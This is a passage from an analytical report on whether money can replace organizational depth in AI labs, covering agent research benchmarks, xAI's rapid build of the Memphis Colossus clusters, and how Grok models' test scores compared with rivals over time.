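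FrontierML, a benchmark that measures how well agents turn money into better models, comes close to testing the question directly. *Import AI 481* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Clark, describes its 21 tasks, which include training language models and making them more efficient. An agent gets 12 hours, a few examples and a budget of $10, $50 or $200 for computing and data. Its developers found that stronger agents reliably did better with more money. In 28% of attempts, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. Capital therefore produced machine-learning results without a human team carrying out the work, but $200 is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a training run that nobody can afford to repeat.

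Agents have done less well at finding new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The test covered only one technique, and the standard was high. Published techniques are the ideas that worked, and most human researchers given the same problem might not have matched this one either. Still, the result suggests that money spent on agents doesn't yet buy original research ideas nearly as readily as it buys competent engineering.

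Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and the top models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, held in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six models in that round met the full standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

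In the October round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first. A team needs the same kind of judgment when a training run goes wrong, and there the mistake would cost far more. Epoch's tasks are mostly analysis and writing about AI, however, so they are only an indirect guide to how well agents would train models. Agents are also improving quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

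AI models' research judgment may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which a Claude model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

What an entrant can do with agents depends heavily on how many research tasks they can perform. Tadepalli rejects the usual assumption that enough weak researchers equal one strong one, pointing out that it would let some number of first-year computer science students outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, agents can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. However many agents a laboratory runs, its research capacity can't exceed

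human researchers × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Suppose an established laboratory has 300 researchers and enough chips to run agents that do the work of 900 more. A newcomer has the same agents but only 100 researchers. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the model gives these research capacities, measured in researchers:

| Share of tasks agents can do | Established laboratory | Newcomer, same agents | Newcomer, unlimited agents |
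|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 420 | 590 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 1,000 | about 37,000 |

At 50%, the newcomer can't catch up by renting agents, however much it spends. At 90%, it needs agents worth about 1,100 researchers instead of 900, a difference a rich owner could easily afford. The numbers of researchers are invented, and the model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which is the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version. It also treats all human researchers as alike. Still, it is a reason to expect that agents could help inexperienced laboratories only a little for some time, and then a great deal rather suddenly.

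That change may come soon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It found that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses this finding and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The estimate is based on 96 software and research tasks with clear instructions and measured completion times. The work left for people in a real laboratory probably includes more of the vague problems on which agents did badly in Epoch's tests, so 60% may be too high.

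A leading laboratory can also use its best model before anyone else can rent it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch's capability index has raised research productivity by about 9%. This figure assumes a fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. At 9% per point, a laboratory whose private model is four points better than anything on the market would be about 40% more productive. An entrant could partly offset this advantage by running more agents.

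An entrant also wouldn't need its rivals' permission to use AI agents. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own chips, now score about as well in cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for research work, an entrant that no laboratory will sell to can still run as many agents as its cluster can hold, though they would be about half a year out of date.

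## Construction records: how xAI built the Memphis cluster in 122 days

The oil and gas companies that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida studied could usually have built faster without paying more. xAI tested how far an owner in a hurry could speed up the construction of an AI data center. In 2024 it wanted 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one place to train Grok 3, after training Grok 2 on about 8,000. Builders quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center, according to *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025), an article on xAI's Grok 3 launch presentation. Musk's team rejected the quotes and looked for an existing building.

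### The factory and its power supply

Electrolux's Memphis factory dated only from 2013 and stopped making appliances in 2022. Phoenix Investors, a property firm, bought the building for $35 million in December 2023, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. xAI leased it from 22 March 2024, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Measured AI's profile of the Memphis sites. The lease gave xAI a finished building of 785,000 square feet, next to a water main with spare capacity. Darana Hybrid, a midsize Ohio contractor, applied for most of the electrical, mechanical and plumbing permits.

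The factory did not have enough electricity for the cluster. Buntz gives its initial supply as 15 megawatts. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps detailed public notes on supercomputers, puts it at 8 megawatts in July 2024, with a substation that could deliver up to 50. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network. At that rate, 8 megawatts would run about 6,000 chips, and 15 megawatts would run about 11,500.

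xAI filled the gap with rented gas turbines, which burn gas from a pipeline to drive a generator and arrive on trailers. Measured AI reports that up to 18 were on the site in June and July 2024. Lockwood identifies at least one as a 16-megawatt model. Eight of that size, added to the existing supply, would have been just enough for the first 100,000 chips. The turbines came from companies such as Solaris and VoltaGrid, which own fleets of them and know how to run them, so xAI didn't need to become a power company first.

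The grid connection took much longer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that generates the region's power, must approve any supply above 100 megawatts. It approved 150 megawatts for xAI on 7 November 2024, and the power came on through a new substation on 1 May 2025, eight months after Musk announced that the cluster was running. xAI paid about $35 million for the substation, which the Memphis utility will own once xAI has recovered the money through rebates on its bill. If xAI had waited for this connection, it could have run only a fraction of its chips before Grok 3 came out in February 2025.

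xAI needed more than money to get a grid connection. Memphis's utility chief refused to support its request for 150 megawatts unless xAI agreed to cut its demand when the grid was short of power. The terms require cuts of 50% to 80% for two to four hours at a time, perhaps four or five times a year. According to Measured AI, this flexibility got xAI connected faster than usual.

xAI can meet those terms because it has its own turbines and a large set of Megapacks, the container-sized batteries that Tesla makes. By Measured AI's figures, the site has more than 240, and each stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours. Together they could carry a load of 300 megawatts for about three hours.

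The batteries also solve a problem that comes from training itself. Thousands of chips calculate at the same moment, then pause to exchange results, so the cluster's power demand can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Kennedy (2024), in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, reports that the team found these swings hard on the installation and used Megapacks to absorb them. This is a small piece of know-how that xAI had to gain by running a large cluster, but later builders could learn it from Kennedy's article.

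### Racks from California, a network from Nvidia

Inside the factory, xAI used racks, or cabinets of servers, that other companies had designed and assembled. In the version Kennedy describes, from the server maker Supermicro, each rack holds eight servers with eight H100s apiece, or 64 chips, so the first cluster needed nearly 1,600 racks. A pump unit at the bottom circulates coolant over the chips, and fans push the remaining warm air through a rear door that works like a car radiator. The rack therefore adds almost no heat to the room, so a former oven factory can house the cluster without the huge air-handling system that a data center might otherwise need.

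Pipes carry warm water from the racks to chillers outside, and xAI initially rented about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, according to Buntz. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the local utility expected the site to use a million gallons of water a day at full capacity.

Supermicro assembled its racks in San Jose, California, and shipped them ready to plug in, according to its chief executive, Charles Liang (Gerut, 2025). This moved much of the skilled work out of Memphis and let Supermicro's staff do it while electricians and plumbers were still preparing the halls. Lockwood notes that Dell supplied about half the racks. The servers and pump units that Kennedy saw were Supermicro products, although Buntz describes the cooling as xAI's own custom system. Supermicro had shown a prototype of the servers at a trade conference in late 2023, before xAI had a building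 for them.

The network mattered as much as the chips. During training, each chip works on part of a batch and all the chips must combine their results before the next step, so one slow connection can hold up the rest. Many large clusters use a specialized networking technology called InfiniBand, but xAI used Nvidia's version of Ethernet, the standard for office networks, with a 400-gigabit link for every chip. Nvidia, which sells the equipment, says the network sustained 95% of its possible data throughput while training Grok, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at this scale (NVIDIA, 2024). The figure measures throughput, which is only one influence on utilization.

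The 100,000 chips sit in four halls of 25,000 each. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, called the cluster the biggest fully connected H100 cluster of its kind. Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI had not designed the four halls to run as a single system. If the rumors were right, xAI could have run four large training jobs at once but would have struggled to train a single model on all the chips.

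xAI's own staff did have to make the parts work together. Buntz reports mismatched firmware (the low-level software that starts a server), tangled network cables, and random errors when a cosmic ray flipped a single bit. Musk recalled tracking down one firmware mismatch at 4:20 in the morning, and the team unplugged cables one after another to see which of them made the system unstable. A vendor can deliver 64 working chips in a rack, but in 2024 hardly anyone had experience of 100,000 failing together. On this part of the job xAI was learning alongside its suppliers.

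Credit is hard to apportion because nearly everyone who has described the project sold something to it. NVIDIA announced that "xAI and NVIDIA" built the facility. Liang told his audience it took "Elon and Super Micro" 122 days. Two storage companies, VAST Data and DDN, both claimed credit for the storage, but Lockwood found no sign of DDN's in the footage of Kennedy's tour. Supermicro paid for that tour, and Musk's team approved it. Still, Kennedy visited both during and after construction, and his remark that only "a surge of experts" could have built the cluster so fast is consistent with the vendors' competing claims. Many of the people who made Colossus 1 work were employed by other companies.

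### What the 122 days count

Musk announced on 2 September 2024 that xAI had brought the cluster online that weekend, and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Counting back 122 days puts the start between 1 and 3 May. But xAI had leased the factory on 22 March, and 122 days from then is 22 July, which fits Measured AI's account that operations began in July. The records don't show which of the two periods xAI meant.

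Other reported dates complicate the timeline. Teslarati reports that an xAI affiliate that later applied to occupy the building was incorporated in March. TeslaMagz's *xAI's Grok 3 Goes Live*, a fan site's account of the launch presentation, says xAI decided in April to build its own data center, which would be after it signed the lease. Hetzner wrote that xAI chose the site only in June. That is probably when the choice became public, since CoStar's *Home to One of the World's Largest Supercomputers* also puts the lease in March. A later CoStar article says xAI had operated the building as a data center since June.

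The end date depends on how many chips had to be working. At the launch presentation, xAI said it took 122 days to get the first 100,000 running. Kennedy met people working on the cabling in August, which suggests the job was unfinished in July, although they may already have been preparing the expansion. By the time of the filmed tour later that year, about 100,000 chips were running. The simplest explanation is that xAI started training on part of the cluster in July and had the rest in place by early September. Nobody has published a count of working chips for either date, or the number of turbines running each week, which would set an upper limit on how many chips could run.

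Another widely repeated figure is 19 days, which NVIDIA gives as the time from the arrival of the first rack to the start of training. Some reports turned it into the time needed to install the whole cluster. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* reports NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that xAI set up all 100,000 chips in 19 days, compared with a normal four years. That would mean installing more than 80 racks a day, which may be possible, but NVIDIA's own statement would be true even if training had begun in a single hall.

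| Period | Days |
|---|---|
| First rack to start of training | 19 |
| Early May to Musk's announcement | 122 |
| Lease to Musk's announcement | 164 |
| Lease to the 150-megawatt grid connection | 405 |

Even the 164 days from lease to announcement are less than a third of 18 months, the shortest time builders had quoted, so the uncertainty about dates doesn't change the main finding much. A buyer who insisted on grid power would have saved less time, since 405 days is about three quarters of 18 months.

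The comparisons are less reliable than the dates. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. Liang's benchmark is a year or longer, and Huang's is four years. xAI's builders started with a finished shell, so the fairest comparison would be with other conversions of existing buildings, which none of the three sources provides.

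xAI then doubled the cluster in a reported 92 days. If that count had started on 22 July, the expansion would have been complete on 22 October, but NVIDIA said on 28 October that it was still under way. A start in September fits better. Musk's post had described the expansion as involving 50,000 H200s, a newer chip with more memory, and Hetzner took him to mean a doubling of computing power. In the end the number of chips doubled as well, to about 200,000. Buntz estimates that they drew 250 megawatts. Since the new grid connection was still months away, most of that must have come from turbines.

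### Colossus 2

The second site is useful evidence because a single fast project might have been luck. xAI bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis for $79.9 million in early 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, followed the work from outside. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) date the start to 7 March and count 119 chillers on the site by 22 August, which could remove about 200 megawatts of heat, enough to cool 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. They conclude that xAI built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months.

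xAI built quickly, but its lead over Oracle and Crusoe's 15-month project was probably smaller than nine months. The six-month figure for xAI only runs until the cooling was ready, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues themselves warn of a lag between a working building and working chips. When they wrote in September, they could see neither a substation nor turbines at the warehouse, and xAI still had to raise the money for most of the chips. Measured AI reports that the building came online in January 2026, ten or eleven months after the purchase. Oracle and Crusoe build data centers for a living, so if xAI had beaten them by nine months with only one such project behind it, construction experience would have to be either easy to buy or not very important.

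SpaceX's prospectus gives a more flattering figure, saying that xAI brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days, but it doesn't give a start or end date with that figure. Counted from the purchase, the 91 days would have ended in late May or early June 2025, long before the building came online by Measured AI's account. The count must have begun well after work on the site did, perhaps when the halls were ready for racks. Measured AI gives 64 days for the next cluster there.

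| Phase | Chips added | Reported days | Chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | 100,000 | 122 | 820 |
| Colossus 1, second | 100,000 | 92 | 1,090 |
| Colossus 2, first | 110,000 | 91 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 | 64 | 1,720 |

If these counts are roughly comparable, xAI more than doubled its pace in under two years, even as the chips used more power and became harder to cool. It seems to have been building organizational depth. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* attributes the improvement to a repeatable method in which xAI puts standard racks into an industrial shell and designs around the rack rather than the room. But the first phase included converting an empty factory, while later phases could start in a building that crews had already prepared, so some of the acceleration may only reflect what xAI chose to count.

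Power supply again constrained xAI's expansion. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, after xAI announced plans for a million chips, the head of the Memphis utility warned that the expansion might be impossible without new infrastructure. For Colossus 2, xAI never filed a final request for large-scale grid power. Instead, it bought a disused power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and began installing turbines there. Mississippi regulators let it run the turbines for up to 12 months without a permit.

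Most of this equipment belonged to Solaris. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, about 400 megawatts of Solaris's 600-megawatt fleet served xAI by September 2025, and xAI accounted for 67% of the capacity Solaris had on order or under contract. The two companies put most of it into a joint company, in which Solaris held 50.1%.

Renting equipment on this scale works for the first company that tries it. An equally rich rival starting in the same year would have found most of Solaris's turbines taken, and in 2024 one customer already had a quarter of the chiller supply. xAI's timetable therefore shows how fast one buyer could build with the country's spare equipment, and several buyers at once would probably have been slower.

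By March 2026 SpaceX put the computing power of the two Colossus sites at about 1.0 gigawatt and described it as the first "coherent" training cluster of that size, meaning that the chips can work as one machine. Measured AI reaches the same total by adding more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, about 450 at Colossus 2 and about 250 at a third building in Mississippi. Colossus 1 is about eight miles from the other two buildings. Fiber-optic cable links all three, but a job that spans them is harder to run than one in a single hall, and the prospectus gives no example of a model that xAI trained on the full gigawatt.

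### What it cost

SpaceX reports capital spending in its AI segment of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rise from about $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion a month. These totals are an upper limit on what the Memphis clusters cost in those 15 months, because the segment also includes the social network X and SpaceX doesn't break them down by site. The spending was far more than the segment could fund itself, since in 2025 it had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion.

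Buildings account for little of the cost. SpaceX bought the Colossus 1 factory in May 2026 for $185 million, several times what its landlord, Phoenix, had paid in 2023 for the same factory and more land. Even that price was less than 4% of the $5 billion that the Tennessee Valley Authority said had been invested in Colossus 1. Chips are by far the largest expense. An investment fund run by Valor Equity Partners and backed by Nvidia, among others, raised $5.4 billion to buy GB200s and lease them to xAI.

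Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that an early draft of SpaceX's IPO prospectus put the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt. Measured AI puts the industry benchmark at about $12.3 million per megawatt. Across the two clusters' 430 megawatts, the difference would be about $4.1 billion. SpaceX removed the $2.7 million figure before publishing the filing and stated only that its construction costs were considerably lower than the benchmark.

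Dierickx and Cool would have expected the opposite, since their theory holds that haste makes an asset more expensive. xAI may have saved more by reusing a building shell and skipping the grid connection than it paid extra for speed. The construction figure may also omit some of the cost, because renting turbines is normally an operating expense, whereas buying a power plant is capital spending. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines for about $2 billion, which suggests how expensive temporary power can be.

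The extra cost of building quickly may not matter much to an owner racing competitors. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay, capacity that came online six months sooner could earn an extra $7.5 billion, well above the entire $4.1 billion difference in construction cost.

### What the money did not buy

Another buyer with the same budget might not have matched this timetable, because Musk brought several advantages that xAI didn't pay for. One was that he was already a large Nvidia customer. In 2024, when Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all competing for the same H100s, Hetzner reported that Musk had pledged to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia hardware that year for Tesla alone. Tesla's years of orders presumably made it easier for xAI to get 100,000 scarce chips within months of signing a lease, while a new customer might well have had to wait behind existing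 ones.

Musk could also draw on Tesla's chips. In December 2023 he redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla, equal to 12% of the first Memphis cluster. xAI didn't lease the factory until three months later, so some of the chips may have been used elsewhere first, perhaps for Grok 2. If Tesla's own projects had to wait, its other shareholders bore part of the cost. Few entrants have a second company with a place in the chip queue, and a chief executive without Musk's control over both firms might have had trouble persuading either board. The Megapacks are a weaker example of the same advantage because Tesla sells them to anyone, although it may have served xAI first.

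xAI also accepted legal risks that many companies would avoid. Measured AI describes the first Memphis turbines as largely unpermitted, and the practice later brought xAI a lawsuit over the larger fleet in Mississippi. A utility, or a cloud company with hundreds of sites and regulators to keep on good terms with, has more to lose from such a dispute. The willingness to go first and argue later saved xAI perhaps eight months at Colossus 1, by the date of the grid connection. Money helped it to take the risk, since it could afford the lawyers, but established rivals had money too and mostly waited for the grid.

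xAI also had engineers who had already trained models on thousands of chips and could tell a faulty cable from a firmware problem. Musk's other companies were used to working fast. Hetzner quotes him telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that anything can be done faster than people think, and reports that he called speed a key part of his five-step management process. SpaceX lists the same five steps in its prospectus as "The Algorithm", with "accelerate" as the fourth, after engineers have simplified the design and deleted whatever they can. This is the kind of tested procedure that counts as organizational depth, and xAI, though new, could draw on it because Musk's rocket and car companies had already developed it.

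These advantages make xAI's timetable a poor guide to what an unknown billionaire could do. They matter less to whether construction needs the organizational depth of a leading AI laboratory, because none of the equipment or skill came from a rival laboratory. The racks, the network, the turbines and most of the installation skill were for sale to anyone the suppliers would serve, and the rest came from companies outside AI research. An entrant without Musk's connections might have needed a year instead of four or five months, which would still have been faster than the quotes xAI turned down.

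It is harder to tell from these records whether the speed helped xAI's models. In July 2024 Musk hoped to release Grok 3 by December and expected it to be the most powerful AI in the world then. It came out in February 2025, five and a half months after the cluster's announced completion. Training, testing and finishing the model on the new chips therefore took longer than the reported 122 days of installing them, and the dates alone don't show how it compared with models rivals had trained in the meantime.

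## Model test scores: how close Grok came to the leading models

This section compares each Grok model with what rivals were selling when it came out, to judge whether the speed of the Memphis project led to better models. It measures the number of months between a Grok model's release and the date the first rival model with the same score went on public sale. Most of the scores below were reported by the models' own developers. Epoch AI infers the computing estimates from details such as model size and number of chips, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

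| Model | Released | Training operations | Score | First rival on sale to match it | Grok's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 73% on MMLU | GPT-4, March 2023 | 8 months behind |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 56% on GPQA Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 2 months behind |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 80% on GPQA Diamond | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 1 month ahead |
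| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 88% on GPQA Diamond | GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | 1 month ahead |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four possible answers, so guessing earns about 25%.

xAI passed the easiest test, reaching a fixed level, quite early. OpenAI released GPT-4 five days after Musk founded xAI, and it scored 86% on MMLU. Grok-1.5, which xAI announced in March 2024, was still short of that at 81%, but Grok-2 reached 88% in August. xAI therefore took 17 months to match the model that was the best in the world when it started, whereas OpenAI had needed more than seven years from its own founding to build it. xAI also did this before its Memphis cluster was running, with about 8,000 chips. A newcomer that only wanted to match GPT-4 didn't need 100,000.

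### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Grok 3 was the first model from the new cluster, and the one-month lead in the table overstates how well it compared with rival models. Two weeks before its release, OpenAI had released o3-mini, which scored 79.7% on GPQA Diamond against Grok 3's 80.2%, a difference of one question on a 198-question test. OpenAI had also announced in December 2024 that a preview of a larger model, o3, scored 87.7%, although customers couldn't use o3 until the following April. Grok 3 was therefore about level with the best models on sale but behind the best model a rival had built.

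xAI's launch charts made the model look stronger than this. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the AIME, they credited Grok 3 with 93%, a score it got by answering each problem 64 times and submitting its most common answer. With one attempt per problem it scored 77%, below the 87% that o3-mini achieved with one attempt. Programmers couldn't connect their own software to Grok 3 until April, which made it hard for outsiders to run the tests themselves. There was some independent evidence in its favor, though. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, an early version of Grok 3 was the first model to pass 1,400 points.

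Grok 4 has a better claim to have briefly matched the leading models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gave it 73 on its index of general ability, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70 each. It also measured Grok 4 at 88% on GPQA Diamond, about eight questions above the previous record of 84%. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 29 days after Grok 4, and the new model scored slightly higher on the index. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 led LMArena for one day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

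The o3 preview also complicates this result, because it had practically matched Grok 4's score seven months earlier. OpenAI used so much computing per question that the model was too expensive to be a practical product. Still, judging by what each company knew how to do, it is probably more accurate to describe xAI as seven months behind than one month ahead.

### The claim in SpaceX's prospectus

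SpaceX says in its prospectus that Grok reached "frontier-level performance" on GPQA Diamond within two years of its first release, faster than rivals reported doing so. It doesn't give the Grok version, the score or the rivals' dates. SpaceX also warns that its statements about market position rest partly on management's estimates.

The first half of the claim is true. Grok 3 and Grok 4 came out 15 and 20 months after Grok-1, so even a reader who discounts Grok 3 can accept Grok 4 as evidence.

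The second half depends on what "frontier-level" means. David Rein and colleagues published GPQA in November 2023, about two weeks after xAI released Grok-1. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018 and couldn't have reported a GPQA score within two years, however good its models were, because the test didn't exist yet.

Anthropic is a fairer comparison because it released its first Claude model in March 2023. Less than twelve months later, it reported that Claude 3 Opus scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond, the best published result at the time. Anthropic thus matched the best models of the day faster than xAI did, but xAI was faster to reach a score of about 80%. Anthropic needed 23 months to reach 78%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. SpaceX's claim is defensible only if "frontier-level" means a fixed score, a definition that favors companies that started later.

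A hypothetical example shows the advantage to latecomers. Suppose a pioneer releases its first model in year 0 and reaches a certain score in year 5. An entrant releases its first model in year 4 and reaches the same score in year 5.5. By SpaceX's measure, the entrant took a year and a half and the pioneer took five years, even though the entrant was always six months behind.

xAI had real help of this kind. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length before answering, which raised GPQA scores sharply. DeepSeek published a method for doing it in January 2025. Grok 3, which came out the following month, had a reasoning mode too. xAI must have been working on it before DeepSeek's paper appeared, but it already knew that the approach worked.

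Counting from a company's founding is more favorable to xAI. xAI took 23 months to release Grok 3, whereas Anthropic, whose founders had worked at OpenAI, took about three years to release Claude 3 Opus. This comparison still favors the company that started later, but a company can't shorten its time by delaying its first model, as it can under SpaceX's measure.

### Falling behind and recovering in 2026

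Staying level with the leading models is the hardest of the three tests, and xAI failed it in the first half of 2026 before recovering very quickly. In May, Grok 4.3 ranked only 17th on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Index score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | May | 38 | 17th |
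| Grok 4.5 | July | 56 | |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 61 | 2 points behind Claude Opus 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | | About equal to Claude Opus 5, by Musk's estimate |
| Grok 4.8 | Limited testing from November | | Below Claude Opus 5.5, by Musk's estimate |

Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) is the source of the first three scores. It put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only two Anthropic models. Grok 4.3's score of 38 isn't comparable with Grok 4's 73 a year earlier, because Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder.

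A gain of 23 points in about three months is hard to explain by computing power alone, since xAI already had a huge cluster when it ranked 17th. The timing suggests that Cursor contributed. Its partnership with SpaceX began in April, and Grok 4.5 was the first model xAI trained with its help, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). That release accounts for 18 of the 23 points. Some people in the industry also credit Cursor, according to 第一财经.

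Another xAI model, Grok Build 0.1 0616, makes the change look even more abrupt. It scores 40 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok Build 0.1 0616*, and its name suggests a version from 16 June. If both scores come from the same edition of the index, xAI went from 40 to 56 in about three weeks. But Grok Build was a cheap model, so it may not have been the best xAI could make in June.

The recovery is good evidence that money can repair a weak position, provided someone is willing to sell. It didn't depend on xAI's co-founders, who had already left. But it doesn't look much like chips replacing organizational depth, because SpaceX went on to buy that depth, paying $60 billion for Cursor, which had years of data about programmers and a team that already worked together. Cursor may also have contributed less to the recovery than appears from the timing, because xAI could have started the training run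 for Grok 4.5, or hired the people who led it, before the partnership began.

By September xAI was falling behind again, though by much less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) that Musk said Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Claude Opus 5.0, not the newer 5.1. Artificial Analysis had tested Opus 5 by 12 August, so on Musk's estimate Grok 4.7 was at least 40 days behind. Musk expected xAI to match Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only with Grok 4.9, two versions later.

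The next version has taken longer than planned. On 14 September Musk said that Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, would finish its main training that week and begin reinforcement learning, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Eight weeks later it was still in reinforcement learning. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* reports that Musk partly blamed the rewrite of xAI's training software and said the model didn't impress him in its current state. Schock's *Grok 4.8* (2026) reports that in early December, after another of Musk's target dates had passed, xAI had still published neither benchmarks nor a release date.

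A software rewrite may be a sensible investment in organizational depth, and one late model is weak evidence of decline. The scores from 2023 to 2026 show instability more clearly. xAI was briefly first in July 2025, 17th ten months later and close to the top again three months after that. A laboratory that could reliably apply the lessons of each model to the next would probably have had a steadier record.

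### Choosing the test

A developer with many benchmarks to choose from can nearly always find some on which its model does well. On 20 August Musk shared a post noting that Grok 4.6 had tied Claude Opus 5 for first place on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, at 59 points each (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). That index covers only multi-step tasks done with tools. On the general index, Grok 4.6 was two points behind.

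Small differences can also look like victories. Artificial Analysis's test of office work, GDPval-AA, compares models' answers in pairs and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. xAI's own comparison gave Grok 4.6 a rating of 1,753 and Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1,741. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point lead means that the higher-rated model should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−12/400)) ≈ 51.7%

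of comparisons, which is close to a coin toss. Artificial Analysis treats the two models as statistically indistinguishable on this test.

xAI's test results for Grok 4.7 raise a similar problem. One of the benchmarks was CursorBench, whose developer now belongs to SpaceX. Deutscher reports that Grok 4.7 also easily beat Claude Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design. Yet only a week earlier, Musk had ranked it below Claude Opus 5.1 and two versions away from the Fable models. Both statements can be true, since a model may be excellent at contracts and circuits and mediocre elsewhere. For judging xAI's overall position, Musk's estimate is probably the better guide, because he had no obvious reason to understate it.

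But selective reporting can't explain the whole recovery. Grok 4.6 won only three of nine further benchmarks in xAI's comparison with Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). If xAI had chosen those tests only to make its model look good, it would have chosen ones on which the model did better. Grok 4.6 also did about as well as Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that Artificial Analysis keeps private, so developers can't easily train a model on its questions.

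### How much computing each gain took

A rich laboratory can match a more skilled one by spending more, and test scores alone would not show the difference. In February 2025, a week after xAI launched Grok 3, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 78% on GPQA Diamond with a single attempt, against Grok 3's 80%. Anthropic said it had trained the model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 implies that xAI used at least four times as much computing for about four more correct answers.

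One would expect this pattern if capital can replace organizational depth at a high price. But this is only one pair of models, and GPQA scores may not reflect what Anthropic was trying hardest to improve. Some of xAI's extra computing may also have improved abilities that a science test doesn't measure.

xAI's own models suggest that method mattered as much as quantity. From Grok-2 to Grok 3, training computing rose about thirteenfold and wrong answers on GPQA Diamond fell from 44% to 20%. From Grok 3 to Grok 4, total computing rose by only about a quarter, but wrong answers fell to 12%. xAI said it had greatly increased the share that went into reinforcement learning. If so, its researchers found a better use for roughly the same budget, which is evidence that by mid-2025 the company had some depth of its own.

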